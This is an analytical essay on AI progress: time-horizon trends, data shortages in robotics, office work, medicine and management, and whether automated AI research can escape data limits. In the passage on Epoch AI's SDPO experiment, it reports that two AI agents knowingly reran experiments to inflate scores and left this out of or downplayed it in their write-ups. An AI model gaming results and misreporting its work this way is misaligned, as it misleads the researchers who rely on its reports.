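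The exponent $\gamma$ depends heavily on the 10-fold figure, which Sourbut offers only as a rough guess. If useful data had been growing 100-fold a year, $\gamma$ would be 0.45, and a slowdown to fourfold growth would lengthen the doubling time to 13 months, instead of the 6.6 months calculated from the 10-fold figure.

### Testing the model's assumptions

Sourbut's model treats $P$ as the share of subtasks an AI hasn't learned to do, so repeated attempts at a task should mostly give the same result. If failures were random slips, six attempts at a task with a 50% pass rate would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. GPT-5's results fit Sourbut's model better. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

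The predicted shape of the curve fits less well. Under the formula, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two- to four-hour tasks in October, so they should have succeeded on about 21% of tasks twice as long, but they succeeded on 35%. For March, the formula predicts 5%, and the actual figure was 13%. Long tasks seem to be easier than a chain of independent subtasks would be. Sourbut anticipated two possible reasons, which are that long tasks may repeat similar steps and that they may offer more than one way to succeed.

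The link to data is the least certain part. Over those years, data, compute, spending and the number of researchers all grew roughly exponentially, and any of them would produce the same power law. Sourbut partly concedes this, noting that data has become hard to count now that developers deliberately produce much of it. The model also doesn't explain why the same trained AI system does better when it has more time to think, which adds no training data.

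Sourbut concludes from the model that training in software and mathematics "very likely won't transfer much" to areas such as medical discovery or robotics. The good fit within software doesn't establish this, because a model with strong transfer would also show a falling failure rate in software, along with falling rates elsewhere. METR's finding that horizons differ enormously between fields is stronger support for his conclusion, as are the RL experiments in which training on mathematics helped some skills and harmed others.

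### Has progress slowed since May 2026?

Sourbut expected time horizons to grow more slowly "quite soon", perhaps once compute growth slowed later in 2026. *METR Time Horizons* had similarly forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. By November 2026 the benchmarks showed no sign of a slowdown.

METR's reported doubling time has fallen from 131 days (about 4.3 months) to 3.6 months, although that trend includes models from before May. From Opus 4.6 in February to GPT-6 Astra in September, the measured horizon rose from about 12 hours to about 40, a doubling every four months. A 6.6-month doubling time would have produced about 25 hours. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. By Naam's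 rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling of the 80% horizon, those rates imply doubling times of about 3.7 and 4.3 months.

GPT-6 Astra also did unexpectedly well when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its 50% horizon in that setting at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same project had forecast a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028. Since this test leaves little room for extra thinking, the gain must come mostly from training.

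The largest claimed acceleration is at Anthropic. With access to the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that the pace stayed the same apart from one jump at Claude Mythos Preview, though Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue for it. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR considered whether a trove of new data had caused the speed-up, and concluded that the data might have started it but couldn't explain why it had lasted.

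That finding fits poorly with a theory in which data determines the pace of progress, but it doesn't refute Sourbut's forecast, which depended on data growth slowing first. Companies don't publish how much practice data they generate, so outsiders can't tell whether that growth has slowed. Anthropic's total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, but practice data can grow faster than that while its share of compute is still rising.

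Six months is also too short for a fair test. In that time, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 if it doubled every four months and by a factor of 1.9 if it doubled every 6.6 months. These results differ by a factor of 1.5, while METR's error for a single model has usually been about a factor of two in each direction. If the slowdown began in May 2026, the two paths would not differ by a factor of four until early 2028, although a trend fitted to many models would reveal the slowdown sooner.

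## Which kinds of work lack the data that coding and mathematics have?

AI has advanced faster in coding and mathematics than in other fields, mainly because people have published a huge amount of finished work in both and computers can check new answers quickly. A bug fix on GitHub, for example, records the code before and after the change, often the discussion that led to it, and sometimes the tests that show it works. Models get their basic knowledge from the published work during pretraining, and automatic checks let them practise millions of times during reinforcement learning.

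Progress in a field where results are easy to check, such as chess, can be a poor guide to progress elsewhere. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) cites a rough calculation that measuring AI by chess in the early 1990s would have given time horizons of hours or days.

The table gives a rough comparison of other fields with coding and mathematics.

| Field | Public record of the work | How to check an attempt |
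|---|---|---|
| Software | Very large, often with intermediate steps | Run tests, in seconds or minutes |
| Mathematics | Large | Compare with a known answer or run a proof checker |
| Office work | Many finished documents, few records of how people made them | Software can check a database entry, but a person has to judge a slide deck |
| Law and medicine | Many rulings and journal articles, few case files | Ask an expert, or wait months for the outcome |
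| Laboratory science | Deep in a few areas, patchy elsewhere | Run an experiment, which takes hours to years |
| Robotics | Very little that includes the robot's movements | Try it on a physical robot, one attempt at a time |
| Management | Results, but rarely the options that managers rejected | Wait years, and then allow for luck |

METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

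### Office work, law and medicine

Some office work is almost as easy to check as code. Barber and Denain describe a task in which a model looks up growth rates for a list of companies on a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, the data screen that financial traders use, and a grader checks its figures against the correct ones. One founder they interviewed expected such tasks to grow rapidly because AI companies favour work that is valuable and easy to measure.

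Other office work depends on information that nobody wrote down. Ho's example is email. Models can write a fluent email faster than any person, but a reply about a possible job or a shared project may depend on a conversation in a corridor or on what the sender wants from the relationship. A company could record more of its staff's conversations, but that would create privacy and security problems.

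Law and medicine have large public literatures, but their working records are mostly confidential. Courts publish judgments but not the arguments lawyers discarded, and hospitals can't simply publish patient files. A hospital can still use its own records for a narrow purpose. Yao (2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a system at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, that finds patients with a particular type of cancer for clinical trials. Specialists wrote eight rules for classifying the records and tested them on 3,200 real records that experts had labelled. The final model was 93% accurate. This is a good result for one classification task, but a doctor does hundreds of different ones.

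Mistakes also do more harm in these fields, so a 50% time horizon is weak evidence of whether a model is ready for the job. On METR's curve with $b = 1$, a model succeeds 99% of the time on tasks 1/99 as long as its 50% horizon. A model with a 40-hour horizon would then reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. Ho made a similar calculation in 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, and got less than a minute. He warns that such estimates are unreliable, and people also fail more often on long tasks.

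### Laboratory science and late outcomes

AI's best-known scientific success came from a field with an unusually good archive. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. The company trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, which biologists had been filling since 1971. That is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens of text used to train language models, but every entry was a measured answer in a standard format. Biologists also ran a regular contest that scored predictions against structures they had not yet published. The archive grew by only about 3,500 structures a year on average, so building a similar one from scratch today might take a long time in another field.

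Weather forecasting has the same advantages, since weather services hold decades of measurements and find out the next day whether a forecast was right. Epoch AI lists weather and biological molecules among the areas where AI tools already make the best predictions. It expects physical research to advance proportionally less than digital research by 2030. Under current rules, any drug that regulators approve by then after clinical trials is already in development.

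Management is harder still, because companies can't rerun a decision 64 times to see which version worked. Suppose one way of organising a project succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%. A company would need about 1,600 projects of each kind to tell them apart reliably. If each project lasts five years, the comparison takes at least five years, even if the company has the money to run them all at once. Developers can ask experienced managers to grade plans instead, but the model will then learn what those managers like, which may not be what works.

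### The gap in robotics

The data gap is best measured in robotics. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large AI model. He compared this with about one year of data in the largest robot dataset. The estimate is reasonable for text, since reading the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's larger V4 model would take about 190,000 years at 250 words a minute without sleep.

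Robot data is scarce because it has to pair video with the movements of the robot's motors. It usually comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task such as folding a shirt. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, points out that every hour of data requires both a robot and an operator, that the operator often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up, collected about 10,000 hours in a year for its first model, according to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*.

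Simulation helps with walking and flying but works badly for handling objects. Goldberg explains that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Working robots also produce data. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages. That is far more data than the general dataset he cites contains, but nearly all of it comes from one kind of work.

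In 2026 developers turned to video of people working, filmed with cameras on their heads. Software estimates the position of the hands in each frame, and the model learns to predict how they will move. Goldberg had doubted that video could give precise enough movements. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, found that rough estimates were still useful in large amounts. They trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video, gave each model a small number of robot demonstrations, and tested it on five tasks such as unscrewing a bottle and moving liquid with a syringe. The average completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The error in predicting hand movements followed this formula:

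$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D$$

Zheng and colleagues define $D$ as hours of video, but their formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if $D$ is in thousands of hours. Even then, the error reaches zero at about 3 million hours, so the trend has to flatten before that.

Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model pretrained on 1 million hours of human video and no robot data. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that, after some training on robots, models scored 20% across 14 tasks with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with 1 million. Each tenfold increase added 11 points on average. At that rate, reaching 95% would take more than 6 billion hours. Some skills appear suddenly, though. Models trained on up to 100,000 hours of video never managed to turn a key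 in a lockbox, but the model trained on 1 million hours scored 90% on that task.

Human video reduces the need for robot data but doesn't remove it. Nvidia trained its GR00T 2 model on 402,730 hours of head-camera video and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) reports that the human video raised success on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. In another test, on 50 tasks new to the robot, the model succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations, 71% with one and 95% with five. But Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) notes that Nvidia had chosen those 50 from tasks on which the model exceeded 80% after five demonstrations. The model also has no sense of touch, and sometimes fails to notice a screw that is only half turned.

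The table converts these datasets into years of continuous recording.

| Data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, teleoperation | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Nvidia, teleoperation | 23,500 | 2.7 |
| Nvidia, human video | 402,730 | 46 |
| Dyna Robotics, human video | 1 million | 114 |
| Goldberg's estimate for text and images | 876 million | 100,000 |

Matching the last row may not be necessary, since an hour of video isn't equivalent to an hour of reading. Variety also matters, and *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) found that more diverse video improved robots' performance, apart from the effect of more hours.

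### Cameras on workers' heads

Many companies now pay people to film themselves doing physical work, to collect training data for robots. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (Yi, 2026) describes a Chinese garment factory that pays its workers an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour to sew with a camera on their heads. The online retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours in two years from up to 600,000 people. The data supplier Micro1 gets more than 160,000 hours a month from about 4,000 people, mostly doing household chores. One of its executives thinks robots will need billions of hours, according to *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026).

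Other suppliers try to capture the movements directly. Generalist, a robotics company, has collected over half a million hours of data with wearable pincers that record small hand movements, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*.

Another supplier told Yang that it could use only about half of the video contractors sent. In The Business Times' *Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time*, the head of a Singapore robotics firm estimated that five minutes or less of each hour is useful, because video doesn't show how hard a worker grips. Preparing the footage also costs more than recording it, at 500 to 700 yuan an hour compared with about 100, according to an industry estimate in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026).

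An increase from Dyna's 1 million hours in August 2026 to JD.com's 10 million by April 2028 would mean growth of about fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest collection would reach Goldberg's 876 million hours in 2031, or in 2033 if only five minutes of each hour were useful. Stockbrokers at Zheshang Securities, whom Yi cites, expect the market for this kind of video to be about 103 billion yuan in 2030. At the 100 to 300 yuan an hour that Yi reports for data collected without a robot, that would buy 340 million to 1 billion hours in that year alone. Both projections are optimistic, because they assume that buyers keep paying before robots earn much money.

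### Recording computer work

Screen recordings should be much easier to collect, since millions of people already work at computers all day. In April 2026, Meta announced software that would log its US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional screenshots. The company said its models needed real examples of how people use computers, according to Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents*. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that after more than 1,500 people signed a petition, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Meta paused the programme in June because the programme had let the whole company see sensitive data, according to *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026).

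American companies may generally monitor staff if they give notice. In Europe, the same tracking would probably break data protection law, according to a legal expert in The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*. Head cameras raise similar problems. A worker in The Indian Express' *Why workers that are helping teach AI robots their trade are worried* feared that he was training his own replacement, and employers could use the same cameras to measure how long people sit idle. The EU's AI Act also requires training data for systems in high-risk areas, such as medicine and education, to be relevant, representative and traceable.

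AI companies also pay for examples of finished work. OpenAI has asked contractors to upload presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs after removing anything confidential, according to News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training*. Contractors must therefore decide what a former employer would consider secret. Forethought notes that OpenAI also reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models step by step, in a project called Mercury. This provides the steps that finished spreadsheets leave out, but only as fast as the bankers can work.

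Software companies can help AI developers build training tasks because they know how people use their products. Barber and Denain list Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, and OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify and Stripe for online shopping. They think such partners often do this, although the details aren't public. Other companies refuse, such as Amazon, which has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over a shopping agent.

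Customers' use of AI products could become the largest source of data on office work. Barber and Denain note that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn its users' work into training tasks. But according to Forethought, AI companies selling to large businesses usually promise never to train on those customers' data.

These sources will probably grow at very different speeds.

| Source | Possible growth per year | Basis | Main limit |
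|---|---|---|---|
| Head-camera video | 4-fold | Dyna's dataset and JD.com's target | Unusable footage and preparation costs |
| Teleoperation | 1.5-fold | Physical Intelligence in 2024, Nvidia in 2026 | A robot and an operator for every hour |
| Expert examples | 2.5-fold | Gartner's forecast of spending on AI data | Quality control |
| Customer records | 3-fold | Recent revenue growth at AI companies | Contracts that forbid training |
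| Screen recordings | No trend yet | Meta paused its programme | Consent and confidentiality |

The figures are crude, especially for teleoperation, where the whole trend comes from two companies' datasets. The amount of screen-recording data could grow many times over in a year if a few large employers agreed to the recording.

### A lasting brake or a backlog?

Forethought treats most of these gaps as data that could be collected but hasn't been yet. It calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience per job. Covering 800 occupations would take 800,000 people and about 540 million hours. At the Chinese prices for recording and preparing video, this would cost roughly $45 billion to $60 billion, or a little over a year of Anthropic's compute spending at its pace in the third quarter of 2026.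 Wages would be higher in rich countries, but screen recordings should cost less to prepare than video. Whether 300 years is enough depends on how efficiently the model learns.

Forethought thinks the bigger uncertainty is whether companies will share their data, since a company's private data may be its main advantage over competitors. An AI company could offer more for the data than the business expects to earn, or train a model that works only for that customer. Once one firm in a competitive industry accepts, its rivals will find it hard to refuse. But Forethought concedes that exclusive deals slow learning, because a model trained on one firm's records learns from much less data than a model trained on every firm's. Owners may also hold out for a higher price, and staff may resist training their replacements.

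Goldberg accepts that enough data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but doubts that investors will wait that long. His estimate of 100,000 years at 2025 collection rates is already out of date, because video of people has since multiplied the supply. The lack of touch data is harder to fix, since filming more people doesn't add any.

The backlog view is more convincing for routine computer work, where the missing data is mostly recordings that a company could buy, for instance by hiring more bankers to build spreadsheets. Robotics may follow within several years if human video keeps proving useful. Money helps much less in drug development or management, where the scarce data is results that take years to arrive, such as the ten-year outcome of a decision.

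## Would AI systems that do AI research escape the data limits?

People learn to run a project or handle laboratory glassware from a few years of experience, which is very little data by the standards of current AI. If AI systems doing AI research could design a learner as efficient as a person, a developer could teach it a job from a few months of recordings, and most gaps in today's training data would stop mattering. Forethought made the most detailed case for this in its September 2026 essay. It concludes that a software intelligence explosion would still accelerate despite data shortages, which would slow it but are unlikely to make it take more than twice as long. That conclusion depends on how much data shortages hold back each generation of AI compared with the last, and there is little evidence on that.

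### Three phases

Forethought splits future progress into partly overlapping phases. In the first, companies keep scaling up training much as they do now until AI matches people at AI research. A software intelligence explosion follows, during which AI's skill at unrelated jobs may rise far more slowly than its skill at AI research. In the broad deployment phase, AI learns thousands of specific jobs from data about each one.

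Data could cause the longest delay during the scaling phase, because the limited transfer from RL may force developers to build data for most parts of AI research. Forethought didn't study this phase closely, so someone who accepts the rest of its argument can still expect a long wait before any explosion starts.

Once AI systems start doing AI research, the quantity of data should matter less. Software progress means reaching the same ability with less compute and data, so it doesn't need a growing dataset, and researchers can run every experiment on the same text. AI companies also do AI research, so they can see where their systems fail at it and build demonstrations, tests and environments to address those failures. They don't have that kind of access to a law firm's daily work.

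### Learning methods that carry over

Forethought argues that learning methods transfer to new domains much better than trained models do. It accepts sceptics' common objection that a neural network trained on chess can't play Go. But AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learns board games by playing against itself, mastered both games with the same method. Researchers designed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. The human brain evolved for life on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory.

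AI companies would also have an advantage over evolution, because they could aim for transfer to new tasks and measure it. They could develop a learning method on coding and mathematics, then test it on World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and old government IT systems. A method that worked on all of these would probably work on physical tasks too.

The examples are good evidence that a method can work in a new field, but the argument also requires that the ability to learn from little data carry over. AlphaZero had to play millions of games of chess and then millions of games of Go, and transformers overtook older image networks only after training on very large collections of pictures. Only one of the examples, the human brain, shows that learning from little data can carry over.

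Models are still far less sample-efficient than people, and Forethought suggests four ways to close the gap:

- Better training from scratch could need less data, though it is unclear how much this has improved for language models so far.
- AI could turn a little real data into a lot of useful synthetic data.
- Models could learn more within a session, where they already learn far more efficiently than in training. This would probably require a memory made of internal representations instead of words.
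- AI researchers could search for an entirely new kind of AI.

If some combination works, Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

### Above expert level

The explosion itself could still run short of good data. Developers now improve data mostly by drawing on skill that people already have. They filter out poor web pages, pay experts to record how they work, or turn existing software into RL tasks. Forethought calls the best data these methods can produce the "human-quality ceiling". An AI that outperforms the experts can't learn much from their demonstrations, so it has to create better data from scratch.

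One way to train AI beyond what human data can teach is iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model thinks about a problem for a long time and its successor learns to give the resulting answer quickly. Another is to set problems that nobody can solve yet but whose solutions someone can check, so that a successful attempt is better than anything a person could have demonstrated. Reinforcement learning on such problems already works. Forethought therefore expects progress to slow once, as AI passes the limit of human data, and then to continue.

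Mathematics offers some evidence that the slowdown is small, since models have gone past expert demonstrations and settled open problems without any obvious pause. But a computer can check a formal proof with little compute. AI research also has objective tests, but they take much more compute, because testing a new training method means training a model, often at several sizes. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's biggest advantage over older networks appeared only in larger runs.

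Progress could instead accelerate faster than the old trend implies after AI passes the ceiling. If data becomes gradually harder to improve as it nears the ceiling, that difficulty has already slowed past progress somewhat, and it would stop growing once AI passed the ceiling. Forethought thinks the one-time slowdown is more likely, because copying an expert and outdoing one seem to be different kinds of work.

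### Techniques that nobody has written about

Forethought calls the other handicap a "paradigm tax". When AI first matches people at AI research, it will probably still need far more data than they do to learn something new. It will make up for this by working faster, running as many copies and drawing on a huge store of human writing. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and pieces of code, as well as from the paper that introduced it. When an AI invents a technique, the only text about it at first would be the AI's own write-up. AI could therefore fall behind people on techniques it invented, even if it matched them on techniques it learned from human writing.

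AI could write the missing tutorials for a new technique and practise it many thousands of times, but this would use compute, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. Companies might also avoid good ideas that cost too much to teach to AI, which would slow progress. People have a similar problem, since nobody has ten years' experience with a new method. Forethought credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the idea that AI should eventually become much better than people at learning new techniques, because thousands of copies can practise at once.

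### Does the handicap grow?

Forethought argues that neither handicap would stop the acceleration, because each makes every later step harder by about the same proportion. In its example, an intelligence explosion would take four months to go from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI, then one month to reach superintelligence. If everything took 50% longer, the steps would take 6 months and 1.5 months, and the second step would still be four times as fast as the first.

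A longer series shows what happens if the proportion changes. Suppose the first research step takes 12 months and each later step takes two-thirds as long as the one before, which adds up to 36 months. Let $h_n$ be the factor by which data problems lengthen step $n$:

$$t_n = 12 \times \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{n-1} \times h_n$$

If $h_n$ is always 1.5, the steps take 54 months in total. If $h_n$ is multiplied by $g$ at each step, each step takes $2g/3$ times as long as the one before, so research accelerates only when $g$ is below 1.5. The table gives the length of each step in months.

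| Research step | No handicap | 50% on the first step only | 50% on every step | Starts at 50%, factor grows 20% a step | Starts at 50%, factor grows 50% a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 14.4 | 18 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 8 | 11.5 | 18 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 18 |
| All steps | 36 | 42 | 54 | 90 | No limit |

Forethought describes the paradigm tax both as a handicap that AI faces once and as one that recurs with every new technique. In either case, the explosion takes well under twice its original length. But if the handicap starts at 50%, growth of only 12.5% a step is enough to double the explosion's length to 72 months.

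Forethought expects a constant handicap because an AI already above the ceiling can't draw on human examples for any further improvement, so the loss is the same each time. This accounts for the lost examples, but it also assumes that the effort needed to replace them stays in proportion.

The handicap from losing relevant human text probably can't grow forever. Each new technique may make the old tutorials less relevant, but once none of them is relevant, this handicap would stop growing. If the handicap factor grew from 1.5 to 2.25 and stayed there, the steps would take 18, 18, 12 and 8 months, so acceleration would start only after the second step.

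Checking results is more likely to be a bottleneck that keeps growing. Erdil and colleagues reported in 2025 that attempts at frontier RL tasks were becoming five times longer each year. Compute stays roughly fixed in a software intelligence explosion, so if smarter models can learn only from ever longer tasks and larger experiments, developers will be able to run fewer of them unless software improvements reduce the compute each one needs. Better sample efficiency would let models learn from fewer attempts, and improving it would be one of the automated researchers' main goals.

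A limit on compute could also end the acceleration. Forecasters often use $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r - 1}$ times as long as the one before. If each step takes two-thirds as long as the last, $r$ is about 2.4. Some algorithmic advances help only in larger training runs, and Forethought thinks software progress might be half as fast without growth in training compute. Halving $r$ to 1.2 would make each step take 89% as long as the last, and the total would rise from 36 months to 108. Halving an $r$ of 2 or less would end the acceleration.

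The guess of one-half matches Forethought's earlier calculation for 2017 to 2025, when efficiency doubled about 14 times but would have doubled only about 7 times at constant compute. Forethought concedes that this dependence on compute could very plausibly block an explosion, but counts it as a compute limit. Some of the efficiency gains need more data as well as more compute, so the two limits are hard to separate.

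### An experiment with one new technique

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that comes close to testing the paradigm tax. Epoch asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that the agents had never seen. The paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes, and it belongs to a family of methods that Forethought lists as a promising route to sample efficiency. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing time on a GPU (the kind of chip used to train AI) and no internet access.

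On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and counting only the legitimate part of the work. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

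Epoch AI then tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out during the project and had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and abandoned it after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result.

The paradigm tax would produce this pattern, since the models had seen a vast amount about older RL methods and very little about SDPO. But they may instead be mediocre at long research projects. Owen and Bye suggest that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks. Testing the models on an equally difficult method with plenty of tutorials would help distinguish these explanations.

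A single method also can't show whether the handicap grows. Epoch AI plans to repeat the exercise. If later models keep falling short of new human methods by about the same margin, a constant handicap would look more likely, but if the margin widens, Forethought's conclusion would be in doubt.

### Choosing what to work on

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a more open-ended task. Each agent had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without help on both papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The sample is small, and researchers may be especially critical of other answers to a question they have just answered themselves. Still, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which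 discusses two such case studies, points out that most evaluations of AI research cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results.

OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some pretraining researchers developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Staff also think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing, though one pretraining specialist doubted this advantage would last long. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at monitoring training runs 79% of the time and at building training and evaluation environments 29% of the time. The second figure matters more here, because AI-built environments would have to replace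 human-built ones above expert level.

AI has done better at refining existing work. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI method that made a piece of AlphaFold's code over 15% faster than the best human versions. Expert engineers said its strategy resembled the best human ones but was better executed. The same article credits people with the deeper advances in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, including Muon, an optimiser that cut training time by 21% in 2024. The company Prime Intellect ran 18 models through 153 attempts at a version of this contest, but it isn't confident that the winning methods would work in real training runs.

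Anthropic's account of its own work is more optimistic. In June 2026 it said that Claude could handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts and that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Even by this account, Claude cannot yet produce the paradigm shifts themselves.

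A reader's comment on the newsletter version of Forethought's essay objects that good research taste goes out of date as a field moves, so an AI has to keep relearning it from a small number of new results. The commenter sees a good chance that no intelligence explosion can accelerate until AI is about as sample-efficient as people. Forethought had answered a similar objection in a footnote, arguing that people would keep doing the parts of research that have little data, and that when AI worked alone, it would get through those parts with constant checking and a lot of extra thinking. These parts would slow AI down a lot, but it could still reach parity by being much better at everything else.

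How much such a weakness would slow progress depends on how much of the work it affects. Suppose that judgement takes up a tenth of the 12-month first step and never gets faster, while the time for everything else falls by a third with each step. The first four steps would take 12, 8.4, 6 and 4.4 months, and the first ten would take about 44 months in total, compared with 35 if judgement sped up too. If judgement took up half of the first step, no step could take less than six months.

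### The speed-up at Anthropic

AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with internal data and about 15 staff interviews. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, based partly on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did earlier, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

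That figure depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices in the analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration and is sure that faster growth in compute isn't the cause, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. If the pace is actually 1.4 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times. Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, up to 12 times faster for their own work, which METR considered very weak evidence.

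Forethought's rough calculation for AI-human parity also gives a twofold speed-up. Forethought assumes that AI and people together put ten times as much thinking into research, and that half of software progress comes from thinking and half from compute. Software would then improve about $10^{0.5} \approx 3$ times as fast and AI as a whole about twice as fast. But Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists people, so the company seems not to have reached parity. Either AI speeds up research sooner than Forethought assumed, or the index overstates the gain. METR says the index may overstate the gain because its tasks are easy to check. METR also says that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

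Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up could give others a road map, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The removed evidence probably wouldn't weaken the case for a speed-up, since METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

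METR saw no sign that a shortage of data would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. In a passage Zvi quotes, METR says it isn't confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding is still some evidence against long delays in the scaling phase, where Forethought thinks data could matter most.

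## Why do forecasters disagree about what narrow data means for timelines?

METR found no sign that Anthropic would run short of data within a year, but it studied one company and one kind of work. Forecasters who consider the whole economy start instead from the observation that AI companies pay experts to build training data for one skill after another. Some conclude from this that general AI is further off than benchmarks suggest, while others think it shouldn't change a forecast at all.

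### A return to expert systems

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's judgement with hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules. They could do well on a narrow problem, but people had to add every new skill by hand. Millidge wrote in August 2025 that AI companies were repeating this on a large scale. The companies' experts record many examples of their reasoning instead of writing rules, and developers train a model to imitate those examples.

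Millidge took the best models' need for so many carefully made examples as a reason for slightly longer timelines. He reasoned that models with this need still lack the core ability to learn that general AI would require. He expected that covering every human skill with such examples would be extremely expensive and very slow, and he doubted that it would suddenly produce superintelligence.

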